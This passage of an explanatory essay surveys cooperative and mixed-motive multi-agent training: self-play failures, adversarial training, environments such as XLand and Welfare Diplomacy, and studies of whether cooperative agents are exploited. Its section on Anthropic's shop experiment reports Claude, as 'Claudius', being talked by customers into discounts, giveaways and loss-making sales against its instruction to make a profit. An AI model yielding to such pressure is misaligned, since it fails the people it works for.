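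Equilibrium strategies also stop being safe when agents play with partners they didn't train with. MacQueen and Wright describe a game in which two players each choose *a* or *b* and get 1 point each if they match, and nothing otherwise. One agent may learn *a* through self-play and another *b*. Both have learned an equilibrium strategy, but together they score nothing. Tossing a coin would guarantee each an average of half a point, which is half of what they would earn if both had learned the same choice.

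The guarantee also fails in zero-sum games with three or more players, where two can gain at a third's expense. In another of MacQueen and Wright's examples, one player chooses to relax or defend, and the other two each attack either that player or each other. If the first relaxes while the others attack each other, everyone gets 0 and nobody gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if both others attack the relaxed player, it loses 2 points and they gain 1 each. Defending would have guaranteed it 0, but self-play can settle on the equilibrium where it relaxes. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) also found, in experiments on two simple multiplayer zero-sum games, that none of the self-play methods it tested consistently secured an equal share in the worst case.

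Self-play can still work well without the guarantee. MacQueen and Wright note that it has produced programs that beat professionals at multiplayer poker. They prove that its strategies remain fairly safe if a game is close to a set of separate two-player zero-sum contests and an equilibrium of the whole game is close to an equilibrium of each contest. Their experiments suggest that poker, as self-play agents learn to play it, nearly meets these conditions. Games that involve alliances are harder for self-play. *Equilibrium Finding in Normal-Form Games Via Greedy Regret Minimization* (2022) describes Diplomacy as a seven-player zero-sum game with both cooperation and competition. One self-play agent did well at Diplomacy against copies of itself but badly against human-like players.

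### Adversaries that sabotage themselves

Opponents expose weaknesses that teammates avoid, so a designer might add an adversary to a cooperative game. In adversarial training, the victim tries to raise its own score while the adversary tries to lower it. This is ordinary play in a two-player zero-sum game, but in a cooperative game the two agents share a score, so the training objective rewards the adversary for lowering its own score. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage.

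They illustrate this with a small cooperative game in which one of the adversary's moves, E, gives the victim −1 whatever the victim does. The adversary always plays E, and the victim learns nothing because every reply scores the same. Something similar happened in the cooking game Overcooked. Earlier methods had trained agents to work badly with unfamiliar partners, and these agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a dish.

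Lauffer and colleagues therefore restrict the adversary to policies that are a best response to at least one policy the victim could play. This rules out move E but allows move D, which is a best response to the victim's move B. If the victim plays A, the adversary responds with D, and the victim can improve by playing B more often. The victim ends up playing A and B equally often, which earns it at least 0.5 on average against any partner that meets the restriction. In a two-player zero-sum game, the restriction changes nothing, because hurting the victim is already the adversary's best response.

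Rational Policy Gradient, their algorithm, enforces the restriction through how the adversary learns. The adversary is trained only to increase its own reward, in a separate copy of the game with a partner called a manipulator. The manipulator is trained to lower the victim's score in the original game. It calculates how a change in its own behaviour would alter the adversary's next learning step, then adjusts its behaviour to make the adversary a worse partner for the victim. This is a form of opponent shaping, which means acting to influence what a co-player learns. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

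In one Overcooked kitchen, an agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner that the algorithm found. The cooks can move around each other in either direction as long as both use the same one, but the agent played as if both would go clockwise, and the partner had learned to go anticlockwise.

The algorithm can also train agents to withstand such partners, though some versions do this better than others. Lauffer and colleagues tested agents in a game where two players score by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. A self-play agent's average reward fell from 0.98 in training to 0.16 under the most damaging attack that passed the test. Under that attack, an agent trained with one version of the algorithm earned 0.84, while agents from another version earned 0.25. All the partners were programs, so the results don't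 show how the agents would do with people.

The restriction also does not prevent selfish harm. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to any move, so the adversary may still defect, and the victim learns to defect too.

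## The view that training should mix both, and how such environments are built

Supporters of mixed training think that agents will need to deal both with co-players worth trusting and with co-players that gain by cheating them, often in the same conversation. An agent never practises with the cheating kind if it trains only on shared reward, and training only on two-player zero-sum games gives it no co-player worth trusting.

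### The argument for mixing

The argument for training on both starts from the work agents are expected to do. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) expects learning agents to take on economic and social tasks that involve social dilemmas, where everyone does better if all cooperate but each participant is tempted to gain at the others' expense. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld expect interactions between AI systems to become more common and higher-stakes as AI controls more of the world. These are forecasts, but an assistant that negotiates with a landlord already deals with someone whose interests partly conflict with its user's.

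Supporters argue that such dealings call for skills that neither purely cooperative nor purely zero-sum games exercise. In a purely cooperative game, players have no reason to lie or break a promise, and they have nothing to bargain over except which of several equally good plans to follow. In a two-player zero-sum game, promises are worthless because any deal that helps one player hurts the other. Trust, commitment and bargaining matter when a deal could help both players but each could gain by cheating. Dafoe and colleagues list credible commitment among the main abilities cooperation requires, alongside understanding others, communicating with them and building institutions.

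These skills can also matter outside mixed-motive games. Players in a zero-sum game with three or more sides can form alliances and betray them. Teammates also need a kind of trust, since two stag hunters with identical rewards must each believe that the other will turn up. But neither has to worry that the other will profit from deceiving them.

Finally, an agent must protect itself without letting every setback start a cycle of retaliation. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma and each copies the other's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. If one defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, and they continue to alternate. The defector earns 1.5 points each round and the other player loses 0.5, so each averages 0.5 points a round instead of the 1 point they earned before the mistake. Baumann notes that more forgiving versions of tit-for-tat can do better because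 they stop this cycle, and warns that escalating conflicts between agents could be a serious security risk in safety-critical systems.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, set out to avoid both failures by building agents that begin by cooperating, try not to be exploited, and try to return to mutual cooperation after it breaks down. Shared reward alone teaches an agent to cooperate but gives it no practice at resisting exploitation or restoring cooperation.

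### Why reading about cooperation might not be enough

The argument so far establishes what agents should be able to do, but not that they must learn it from mixed rewards. A language model may already have learned it from the many accounts of bargains, promises and betrayals in its training text.

*Same Method, Different Task* responds that predicting a social situation is different from having something at stake in it. A model can predict what a fisherman in a story will do without losing any fish itself. Text also rarely shows what would have happened if somebody had chosen differently, so it is a poor guide to the incentives behind their choice.

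The paper's pilot experiment gives this idea a little support. It used 540 agents based on three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro). Groups of four drew materials from a common stock over eight periods. In one version, the prompt described the payoffs, but nothing carried over from one period to the next. In another, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 every period, and dropped out if the reserve reached zero. To survive all eight periods, an agent had to draw an average of at least 13.75 units a period.

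Without a reserve, the Claude agents took 17.7 units more in the last period than their mid-game average, as if they no longer had a reason for restraint. With a reserve, they took only 6.0 units more. Yet between 22 and 32 per cent of the agents with reserves went bankrupt, even though the program granted every request up to 36 units in full. The 13 of 60 Claude agents that went bankrupt had drawn an average of 13.4 units a period, just below what they needed. None of the 540 agents adopted a policy of always taking the maximum, whereas about 30 per cent of people in a comparable type of experiment are free riders, who leave the sacrifices to others.

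However, the simulation contained no social dilemma. One agent's withdrawals could not hurt another, because the program met every request in full and always replenished the stock, even after a group had emptied it. The paper acknowledges this, and that the experiment trained none of the models. The results show that agents respond to lasting consequences, but they can't show that training on mixed incentives would make agents better at cooperation.

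*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) makes a related case for Softmax, a research lab that builds multiplayer environments for AI agents. The essay discusses an online poll in which everyone presses a red or blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives; otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Language models that answered quickly tended to choose blue, and models that reasoned at length tended to choose red, often because red guarantees survival whatever others do. Agarwal cautions that small changes in wording change the answers.

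As in the Stag Hunt, the better choice depends on what the other players will do. A blue vote only adds a death if almost everyone presses red, but if a narrow majority presses blue, switching to red endangers everyone who pressed blue. Agarwal worries that models repeat a cooperative habit when they answer quickly and solve a formal puzzle when they answer at length, without working out in either case what sort of population they are in. Models became much better at programming once they trained on problems with checkable answers, and Agarwal expects bargaining, reputation and credible commitment to need similar practice.

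That comparison is plausible, but social problems are harder to grade. A test can show whether a program runs, while the quality of a bargain depends on whose payoffs count and what else the other side would have accepted, and the other side may also be learning.

### What supporters hope to produce

Supporters of mixed training have different goals. Dafoe and colleagues want a broad research programme on cooperation, including the neglected area of mixed-motive games. Baumann wants agents that achieve high joint welfare with people and with other agents. *Same Method, Different Task* is mainly about simulating human societies, and its test of success is whether a population contains conditional cooperators, free riders and punishers in roughly human proportions. A population with no free riders would fail that test, even though most people would want it as a workforce.

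Softmax aims for "organic alignment", which its *Align to flourish* describes as individuals who depend on one another coming to share the goal of the group's flourishing, much as the cells of a body do. Mixed incentives are then a way to reach common interest, rather than to cope with its absence. In *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Softmax's founder Emmett Shear says he wants agents to cooperate and compete in every kind of game and team situation, including ones where teams form, break up or change the rules. This plan follows how language models are trained, first on text of all kinds and then for special purposes. Shear also says that such agents are harder to train well, because other agents behave unpredictably and an agent that has adapted too closely to familiar ones does badly.

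No designer can include every possible game, so the plan leaves open which games to use and how to reward the agents. Researchers have tried several approaches.

### Sliding one game from rivalry to teamwork

The simplest approach is to keep a game's rules and change the rewards for its outcomes. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) did this with the video game Pong. Two agents each controlled a paddle. When one missed the ball, it always received −1, and the agent that scored received a number ρ, which the researchers set between −1 and 1.

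Kalai and Kalai's method of splitting a game into a common-interest part and a zero-sum part shows how this changes the incentives at the end of a rally.

| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Scorer, misser | Common part, to each | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 1, −1 |
| 0 | 0, −1 | −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| −1 | −1, −1 | −1 | 0, 0 |

At ρ = 1, Pong has its usual competitive scoring, and the agents learned to score against each other. At ρ = −1, both agents lose a point whenever the ball goes out of play, and they learned to sustain long rallies. At values in between, both have some incentive to prolong the rally, but each would still prefer that the other miss the ball.

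The experiment showed early on that the same learning algorithm can produce rivals or partners depending on one number, ρ. But each pair of agents trained with a fixed ρ, so no agent had to work out whether it was in a contest or on a team. An agent could learn to do that only if ρ varied during training and the agent could infer its value from the rewards or from its co-player's behavior.

### Drawing tasks from a wide range

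A designer can also vary the games themselves, as Google's AI laboratory DeepMind did in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). The paper introduced XLand, a system that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. XLand builds goals from simple relations between objects and players, such as holding a purple sphere, standing near a yellow pyramid or seeing the other player.

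Because every goal is made of these relations, the researchers could calculate how competitive a game was before anyone played it. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and compares the possible combinations of relations that give the players the same reward with those that give them different rewards. If two players both want the sphere to be next to the pyramid, they always succeed or fail together, and the game scores 0. In hide-and-seek, the seeker wants to see the hider and the hider wants to stay out of sight, so exactly one of them succeeds at any moment, and the game scores 1. Many games score in between. If one player wants to hold the sphere and the other wants to hold either the sphere or the pyramid, both can succeed, but they may also compete for the sphere.

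The measure lets a designer check that the training tasks cover the whole range. But it counts logical combinations, some of which may be very hard to reach. A game in which both players could succeed in principle may be a pure contest in practice if the only pyramid is on an inaccessible ledge.

XLand's training also filtered tasks by difficulty, dropping those that an agent currently found too easy or too hard. Agents in the last of five generations each played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. They could then make progress on nearly all the unfamiliar tasks set aside for testing. This is good evidence that variety produces general competence, but worlds, goals and co-players all varied at once, so the result doesn't show how much the mixture of cooperation and competition contributed.

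### Giving a zero-sum game joint gains

Diplomacy already combines alliances with conquest. The board is a map of Europe before the First World War, and seven players each command one of the great powers. The powers start with 22 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each centre can maintain one army or fleet, and a player who controls 18 centres wins.

All units are equally strong, so a unit needs support from another to dislodge a defender, and the defender can be supported too. Before each move, players negotiate in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. No rule enforces promises, so a French player may promise to support a German attack and march into Germany instead. Because a small power can rarely advance alone, players have to rely on people who will eventually have a reason to betray them.

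In the standard game, two allies can both grow only at someone else's expense, by taking centres that a third player holds or wants, and only one player can reach the 18 centres needed to win. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) removes the victory condition and fixes the length of the game. Every year, each player earns one welfare point for each centre that isn't maintaining a unit, and aims to collect as many points as possible.

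A power with five centres and five units earns nothing, but if it disbands two units, it earns two points a year. If every power keeps a unit for each of its centres, all seven earn nothing. If they all disarmed completely and controlled the whole map between them, they would earn a total of 34 points a year. Disarming creates points, while capturing a rival's centre only moves potential points from one player to another. But disarming also makes a power easier to invade, since even a single army can walk into an undefended centre. Each player has to decide how far and how quickly to disarm, given what the neighbours say and do.

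Mukobi and colleagues tested language models that had received instructions but no special training in the game. The models achieved high total welfare, but players who turned to conquest could exploit them. The rule change exposed a difference between cooperativeness and robustness that a score for total welfare would have hidden. The researchers didn't test whether training on Welfare Diplomacy would produce both qualities.

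### Fixing the payoffs and varying the reward

Changing the rewards in Pong changes both what the outcomes are worth and what the agents are trying to achieve. Separating the two can be useful, and *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) presents a set of 20 environments that does so. The name comes from "coopetition", a management research term for relationships in which firms create value together while competing over who gets it. Samsung and Sony, for example, made screens in a joint venture while selling rival televisions.

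In every environment, each agent chooses a number for how much it cooperates. The environment then calculates each agent's payoff, such as a firm's profit. A separate layer turns the payoffs into the rewards the agents learn from, in one of three modes. In the private mode, each agent learns from its own payoff. In the cooperative mode, all agents learn from a team objective. In the integrated mode, each agent learns from its own payoff plus the payoffs of others, weighted by how much it depends on them.

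These degrees of dependence form the interdependence matrix, a table with a row and a column for each agent. The entry D<sub>ij</sub> is how much agent *i* depends on agent *j*. It works like the social weight λ, except that it can differ for every pair and in each direction. For example, a small supplier may depend heavily on a large manufacturer that could easily replace it.

This asymmetry can raise an agent's reward while lowering its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a threshold of one third, suppose the supplier gives the manufacturer's payoff a weight of 0.5 and the manufacturer gives the supplier's a weight of 0.2. Only the supplier's weight is above the threshold, so the supplier cooperates and the manufacturer defects. The supplier loses half a point every round, but its reward is −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25, which is higher than the 0 it would get if both defected. Keeping payoffs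 separate from rewards allows a researcher to notice the loss.

The environments fall into four groups, covering dependence between agents, trust and reputation, collective work, and reciprocity. Some involve two agents and others a larger network. In the trust environments, bad behaviour damages trust three times as strongly as good behaviour builds it. Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms in every environment and reward mode, with seven random starting points each, making 6,720 combinations in all. For comparison, they also supply reference strategies calculated from game theory and 101 fixed levels of cooperation.

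Pant and Yu report that the structure of the payoffs can lead agents to cooperate even when cooperation itself isn't rewarded. They also found that certain algorithms broke down numerically under some reward modes and stopped producing usable results. It is therefore useful to test an algorithm in several modes, since a comparison under shared reward may be a poor guide to how the same algorithms would perform with mixed incentives.

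To show that the environments resemble real relationships, Pant and Yu matched four of them to historical cases. They report validation scores of 98.3 per cent for Samsung and Sony's joint venture, 81.7 for the alliance between Renault and Nissan, 86.7 for the Apache web server project and 87.3 for Apple's App Store. These scores deserve some caution because the same researchers built the models, fitted them to the cases and scored the fit, and a model with adjustable parameters can match a known history without being able to predict a new one. The scores are also for the environments, and are not evidence that an agent trained there would handle a real business partner well.

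Another limitation is that each action gets a single number on a scale with cooperation at one end and competition at the other. Pant and Yu note that other management researchers treat the two as independent, so that a firm can do a lot of both. Sharing a patent while undercutting a partner's prices, for example, would be hard to represent as one point on the scale.

### Letting another learner set the incentives

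In all of these designs, a person chooses the incentives. Baumann instead used a planning agent, which observes the players and gives them extra rewards or penalties. It estimates how changing these incentives would affect the players' next learning step, then adjusts the incentives to raise the players' total payoff.

Baumann tested this in three two-player games that differ in why a player might defect. In Chicken, each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, so the motive for defecting is greed. In the Stag Hunt, the motive is fear of hunting alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives. The players began with a 25 per cent chance of cooperating and trained for 4,000 episodes. They learned to cooperate in all three games when the planning agent was present, but learned to defect with high probability without it.

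When Baumann then switched the planning agent off, cooperation lasted in some games but needed continued intervention in others. An agent in training may therefore appear cooperative only while the designer is rewarding it for cooperating. Even where the rewards had to continue, the amount required fell over time.

The planning agent changes incentives from outside, which works only where someone has the authority to do so. For agents without such a supervisor, Baumann proposes a gradual form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent estimates how cooperative its co-player is and roughly matches that level. Two agents that can't manage full cooperation may still settle on partial cooperation that is better for both than complete defection.

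### Softmax's Alignment League

Softmax runs public leagues that people submit agents to. As Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* explains, the Alignment League began as a set of games for measuring how good a teammate an agent is. It assigns agents to teams at random and looks for those that make their teams do better than expected. This is a form of cross-play, since agents have to work with unfamiliar teammates.

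The league's first game was Cogs vs Clips. According to Softmax's software guide, *CoGames*, teams of agents called Cogs capture and defend junctions on a map. Miners gather resources, Aligners capture neutral junctions, Scramblers disrupt enemy junctions and Scouts explore. No role can succeed alone, and agents can see only part of the map. At every moment, they earn a reward in proportion to the territory they control, and the team receives a collective score. Tournament organisers place submitted agents in teams, run repeated matches and remove the weaker entries.

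In Cogs vs Clips, as the guide describes it, submitted agents play against scripted opponents called Clips, not against rival teams of submitted agents. The software could also run maps with several teams. The agents compete for places on the leaderboard, but within a match they share an interest in beating the Clips. The game mainly tests teamwork, and Softmax listed coordination between several groups as a later goal.

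Softmax has since retired the CoGames software in favour of a platform called Coworld, according to the package's download page, PyPI's *cogames* (2026). Cogs vs Clips, the cooperative game with which the Alignment League started, continues there as a daily league without rival teams. Softmax's leagues now also include games with other incentives, in which teams can be rivals. In Softmax's *Vizdoom Deathmatch*, four agents fight another four. One version of a strategy game called Battlecode has two clans of rats, which Softmax describes as allies against computer-controlled cats until one clan betrays the other.

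Softmax's *Ledger* is the Coworld league closest to the case for mixed incentives. Eight agents play 14 rounds in pairs, and each meets every other agent twice. Half of the pairings are a Prisoner's Dilemma. In 30 per cent, the pair plays a trust game, in which one agent invests and the other chooses what share to return. In 20 per cent, it plays an ultimatum game, in which one agent proposes how to divide a sum and the other sets the lowest offer it will accept. Fair play earns 6 coins in all three games, successful exploitation earns 10 to 12, and the victim gets nothing. Agents keep the same name throughout, can see everyone's past moves and can post reviews of their partners, so a bad reputation carries over to later rounds.

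An agent's final score is the median of its 14 payoffs, the midpoint between the seventh and eighth when ranked. Softmax chose the median so that a few agents couldn't inflate one another's scores by handing over large payoffs. But it also weakens the incentives that make the game interesting. An agent that is exploited six times and gets 6 coins in each of its other eight meetings scores 6, the same as one that nobody exploited. An agent that exploits six partners and plays fair with the other eight also scores 6, because exploitation raises the score only if it succeeds in at least half of the meetings.

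In round 359, all seven entrants tied on 6. This could happen if everyone played fairly, but also if there were a good deal of exploitation. An average would distinguish the two, but it would bring back the problem of collusion. Ledger also differs from ordinary training because an entry is a set of written instructions for Claude, Anthropic's language model. Entrants can improve their instructions between rounds, but the model's weights don't change.

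### Mixing within a game and alternating between games

Designers can combine cooperation and competition in the same game or alternate between games that contain only one of them. Yuan and colleagues took the second approach, training one model on two competitive games and a cooperative one. Alternating is easier because designers know what good play looks like in each pure game, and an agent gets a clear signal about whether it is improving.

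Alternating between common and zero-sum games leaves out the difficult choice that players face in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kalai and Kalai's split turns the dilemma into a common game, where cooperating adds half a point to both players' payoffs, and a zero-sum game, where defecting gains a player 1 point and costs the other 1. If two agents play these as separate games with separate moves, they cooperate in the common game and get 1 point each, and defect in the zero-sum game and get 0 each. Their total is the same as for mutual cooperation in the original dilemma.

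In the original dilemma, a single move counts in both parts, and the gain from defecting outweighs the loss, so both agents defect and get nothing. An agent could therefore master the two parts separately without learning how to trade one off against the other. Pant and Yu make a similar point about business alliances, where cooperation and competition shape every decision at once.

Alternating between cooperative and competitive games can still teach an agent to recognise which kind it is in, provided that it can't tell from their appearance. If every cooperative game involves cards and every competitive one a board, the agent can learn to cooperate when it sees cards. It would learn more from games that look alike but have different payoffs, such as versions of Pong with different values of ρ.

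Mixing the incentives within a game isn't enough to teach cooperation either. A selfish agent still learns to defect in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so something in the environment has to make cooperation worthwhile. Repetition can do this. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *q* of another, and that the co-player cooperates until the agent defects once and never again after that. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 1 a round, for an expected total of 1/(1 − *q*). An agent that defects at once earns 1.5 and then nothing. Cooperation is better if

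1/(1 − *q*) > 1.5, that is, if *q* > 1/3.

A training environment that resets after every round removes this incentive. *Same Method, Different Task* therefore recommends environments with lasting consequences, such as reputations that agents can damage and resources that don't replenish. Even then, repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the co-player always defects, the agent's best response is to defect too, so what it learns depends on its co-players as well as the payoffs.

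The same paper proposes an experiment comparing ordinary language models, models whose choices have lasting consequences within a game, and models trained on those consequences. Each would play both zero-sum games, where conflicting interests are easy to see, and mixed-motive games, where an agent has to weigh its own gain against the group's. The paper predicts that only the trained models would develop a human-like mixture of cooperators, free riders and punishers.

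## Whether cooperatively trained agents are exploited

A co-player exploits an agent when it gains at the agent's expense because the agent keeps cooperating. Cooperative training can lead to this either because the agent's reward does not count the loss or because the agent never learned how to respond to defection. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ.

### Why an agent would keep cooperating with a defector

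When an agent with a shared reward (λ = 1) cooperates with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, its reward is the defector's gain of 1.5 minus its own loss of 0.5, or 1. If it also defects, its reward is 0. Cooperating therefore gives it a higher reward however many times the co-player defects. It keeps cooperating because its reward doesn't treat being exploited as a net loss, not because it has failed to learn the game.

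An agent can also keep cooperating because it has had little practice responding to defection. Suppose it sees its co-player's last move and trains only with cooperators. Training then rarely adjusts its response to defection, so what it does after a defection depends on how its neural network generalises. Even a selfish agent can have this problem. If all its training partners retaliate, it learns to cooperate in every round, and then seldom sees a defection that it didn't provoke.

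Hsing and colleagues' "seed" model had a more direct reason to put up with defection, since its training examples contained no arguments for retaliation.

### A hundred rounds against a defector

Suppose a co-player defects in each of 100 rounds. An agent that always cooperates loses half a point each round and ends at −50, while the defector ends at 150. Tit-for-tat loses half a point in the first round, when it cooperates, and nothing after that.

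Many co-players adapt, so the table also includes one that knows the agent's strategy and plays whatever earns itself the most. Against tit-for-tat, this co-player cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last, when the agent can no longer respond.

| Agent's strategy | Co-player | Agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always defects | −50 | 150 | 100 |
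| Tit-for-tat | Always defects | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | Adapts | −50 | 150 | 100 |
| Tit-for-tat | Adapts | 98.5 | 100.5 | 199 |

An agent with λ = 1 maximises the total in the last column. Against the constant defector, that total is 100 if the agent always cooperates and 1 if it plays tit-for-tat, so practising with such a co-player would only strengthen the agent's habit of always cooperating. Against the co-player that adapts, tit-for-tat gives the higher total, because the prospect of retaliation keeps the co-player cooperating for 99 rounds.

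An agent trained on a shared reward can still learn to retaliate, provided it trains with co-players who respond to its actions. If the co-player always defects, the designer has to lower the agent's social weight below the one-third threshold. An agent that can choose its partners might leave instead. Retaliation isn't a complete defence, since a co-player can extort an adaptive agent by cooperating just often enough to make giving in worthwhile.

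### Selfish and prosocial negotiators

An early experiment varied both the reward and the training partner. Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, trained small neural networks to negotiate a contract with six possible clauses. Each side privately values some clauses positively and others negatively, and its best possible contract is worth 12 points and its worst −12. The two sides take turns proposing which clauses to include. They reach a deal when one repeats the other's offer, and the negotiation fails if there is no deal after 30 offers.

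Selfish agents received their own points as reward, or a penalty if the negotiation failed. Prosocial agents received their own points only if both sides came out ahead and no other contract could have given one side more without giving the other less. Otherwise, they received the same penalty. This differs from λ = 1 because a prosocial agent still prefers a contract that gives it more.

The researchers trained each kind of agent with a partner of its own kind and with one of the other kind, which produced four agents, and then tested the agents in 30,000 negotiations. They also trained a fifth agent to choose, at each turn, which of the other four would make its offer. This agent practised against all four, and its reward was the sum of both sides' rewards. The table shows how these agents did against the most selfish one, which had trained with another selfish agent. A score of 1 represents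 the maximum of 12 points.

| Agent | Its score | Selfish opponent's score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial, trained with a prosocial partner | 0.44 | 0.75 | 90% |
| Prosocial, trained with a selfish partner | 0.50 | 0.70 | 93% |
| Selfish, trained with a prosocial partner | 0.42 | 0.48 | 59% |
| Chooses among the four | 0.54 | 0.66 | 86% |

Selfish agents outscored prosocial ones in every pairing. Practice with a selfish partner narrowed the prosocial agent's deficit from 0.31 to 0.20, even though it hadn't met this opponent before. On these figures, inexperience explains about a third of the deficit, and most of the rest probably comes from the reward. The estimate is rough because each row describes a single trained agent, and another training run might have given a different result.

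The prosocial agents were nevertheless right to give way. The selfish agent in the third row held out, reached a deal only 59 per cent of the time, and ended up with less than either prosocial agent. Contract negotiation here resembles Chicken more than the Prisoner's Dilemma, since conceding to a stubborn opponent is better than getting no deal. A large gap between two agents' scores therefore shows which one got the better deal, but not that the other could have done better by being tougher.

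The agent that could choose among the four did best. It learned to open with selfish offers and become more generous later, which Sunder and colleagues consider a reasonable way to seek a high score and still reach a deal. It also had the advantage of having trained against this opponent. Its reward can't explain its better share. The two sides' scores add up to 1.20 with this agent and to 1.19 and 1.20 with the two prosocial agents, so an agent rewarded for the sum gains almost nothing from a fairer split.

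Thirty-eight of the researchers' colleagues played three games against each agent. They received a bonus for every game in which they outscored the agent, which gave them a reason to play ruthlessly. Against people, the two prosocial agents scored 0.58 and 0.57, and the two selfish agents scored 0.58 and 0.61. The people scored 0.62 and 0.57 against the prosocial agents but only 0.44 and 0.39 against the selfish ones. Prosocial training therefore lowered the agents' scores only slightly and raised the people's scores considerably.

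### People who take advantage of machines

People may also treat an agent differently if they know it is a machine. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Algorithm exploitation* by having people play simple games for money, once each, with either another person or an AI agent. In their Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

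When a person handed over the decision, 75 per cent of second players chose the equal split, compared with only 34 per cent when an AI agent did so. The second players had expected people and AI agents to cooperate about equally often, so distrust of machines doesn't explain the difference.

Handing over the decision earns the first player more points on average than keeping 30 only if more than 43 per cent of second players return the favour, which gives the first player 70. A person who handed it over could expect about 53 points, and an AI agent about 24. A selfish agent would learn from such encounters to stop at once and keep the 30. An agent with λ = 1 would keep handing the decision to people even if every one of them took the 100, because the players' total would still be 100, compared with 60 if it stopped.

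In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 49 per cent of people cooperated with a person and 36 per cent with an AI agent. In Chicken, the figures were 69 and 56 per cent. In the Stag Hunt, they were 86 and 80 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. People seem to have wanted the money and to have had fewer scruples about taking it from a machine. If they had mainly wanted to beat machines, they should have deserted the AI agent in the Stag Hunt too, because a player who deserts a cooperative partner in that game earns more than the partner, though less than by cooperating.

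The experiments tested people's reactions to an AI label rather than the effects of cooperative training. The AI agent was a program that cooperated as often as people had in the same role, and nobody played with it twice. In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, makes the stronger prediction that people will exploit a robot once they realise it will cooperate no matter what. This is plausible, but testing it would require repeated games in which people have time to learn that the agent always cooperates.

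The effect also varies between countries. The 2021 figures come from participants in the United States. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan. There, 66 per cent of second players returned a person's trust and 56 per cent returned an AI agent's. The difference wasn't statistically significant, though a study of this size could have missed a modest one. An AI agent that trusted these players could expect about 39 points, which is still more than it would get by not trusting them.

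On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited the AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. The Japanese data are from the summer of 2021, before chatbots were widely used, and attitudes may have changed since.

### A shopkeeper that gave things away

In 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a real shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a mini-fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026). Customers could message Claudius on Slack.

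Anthropic reported that customers talked Claudius into handing out many discount codes, and that other people then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. Claudius also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) adds that employees goaded it into selling such cubes at a substantial loss, and that the shop lost money over time.

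This is a fairly pure case of exploitation, but its cause is uncertain. Claudius wasn't instructed to be generous. The instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend* were to generate profits, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Training for helpfulness may have given Claudius a habit of agreeing with whoever wrote to it.

Poor business sense is another possible cause. Claudius charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take one for free, and it kept the price after a customer pointed this out. If the only problem were a tendency to please customers, it would have cut the price. It also offered Anthropic's staff a 25 per cent discount although, as one of them objected, they made up nearly all of its customers. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same shop with a model of similar ability that hadn't been trained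 to be helpful.

In a second phase, Anthropic placed another AI agent above Claudius to set business goals and approve its strategies. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that discounts then fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, and that the shop became profitable, though it calls the supervisor's results mixed. This reorganisation may have prevented much of the exploitation without new training in bargaining. But Anthropic also pointed to the rapid improvement of language models in the meantime, so the supervisor may not account for all of the change.

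### Kinder answers to survey questions

Some direct evidence suggests that the later stages of training make language models kinder, at least in the answers they give. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, described real survey respondents to a range of models and asked the models to answer as those people would. The 406 questions came from three large social surveys and a study of decisions about risk. The researchers then compared the models' answers with the respondents' own.

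To measure the difference, they ranked each question's options from least to most benevolent and scored them by rank, so four options score 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The bias is the models' average score minus the people's. Across all models and types of question, it was 0.027, equivalent to about 11 in every 100 answers moving up one option on a four-option question. The bias was largest on questions about avoiding harm (0.066) and appearing in a good light (0.059), and smaller on questions about helping others.

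The researchers traced the bias to post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. In the Qwen2.5 family, post-trained models gave more benevolent answers than their base models at four of the five sizes tested. This is reasonable evidence that post-training shifts the attitudes a model expresses.

It is much weaker evidence about exploitation, because the models answered questions on behalf of other people, with no co-player and nothing to lose. A model could overstate how kind the average American is and still retaliate promptly in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

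### Models that retaliate and models that free-ride

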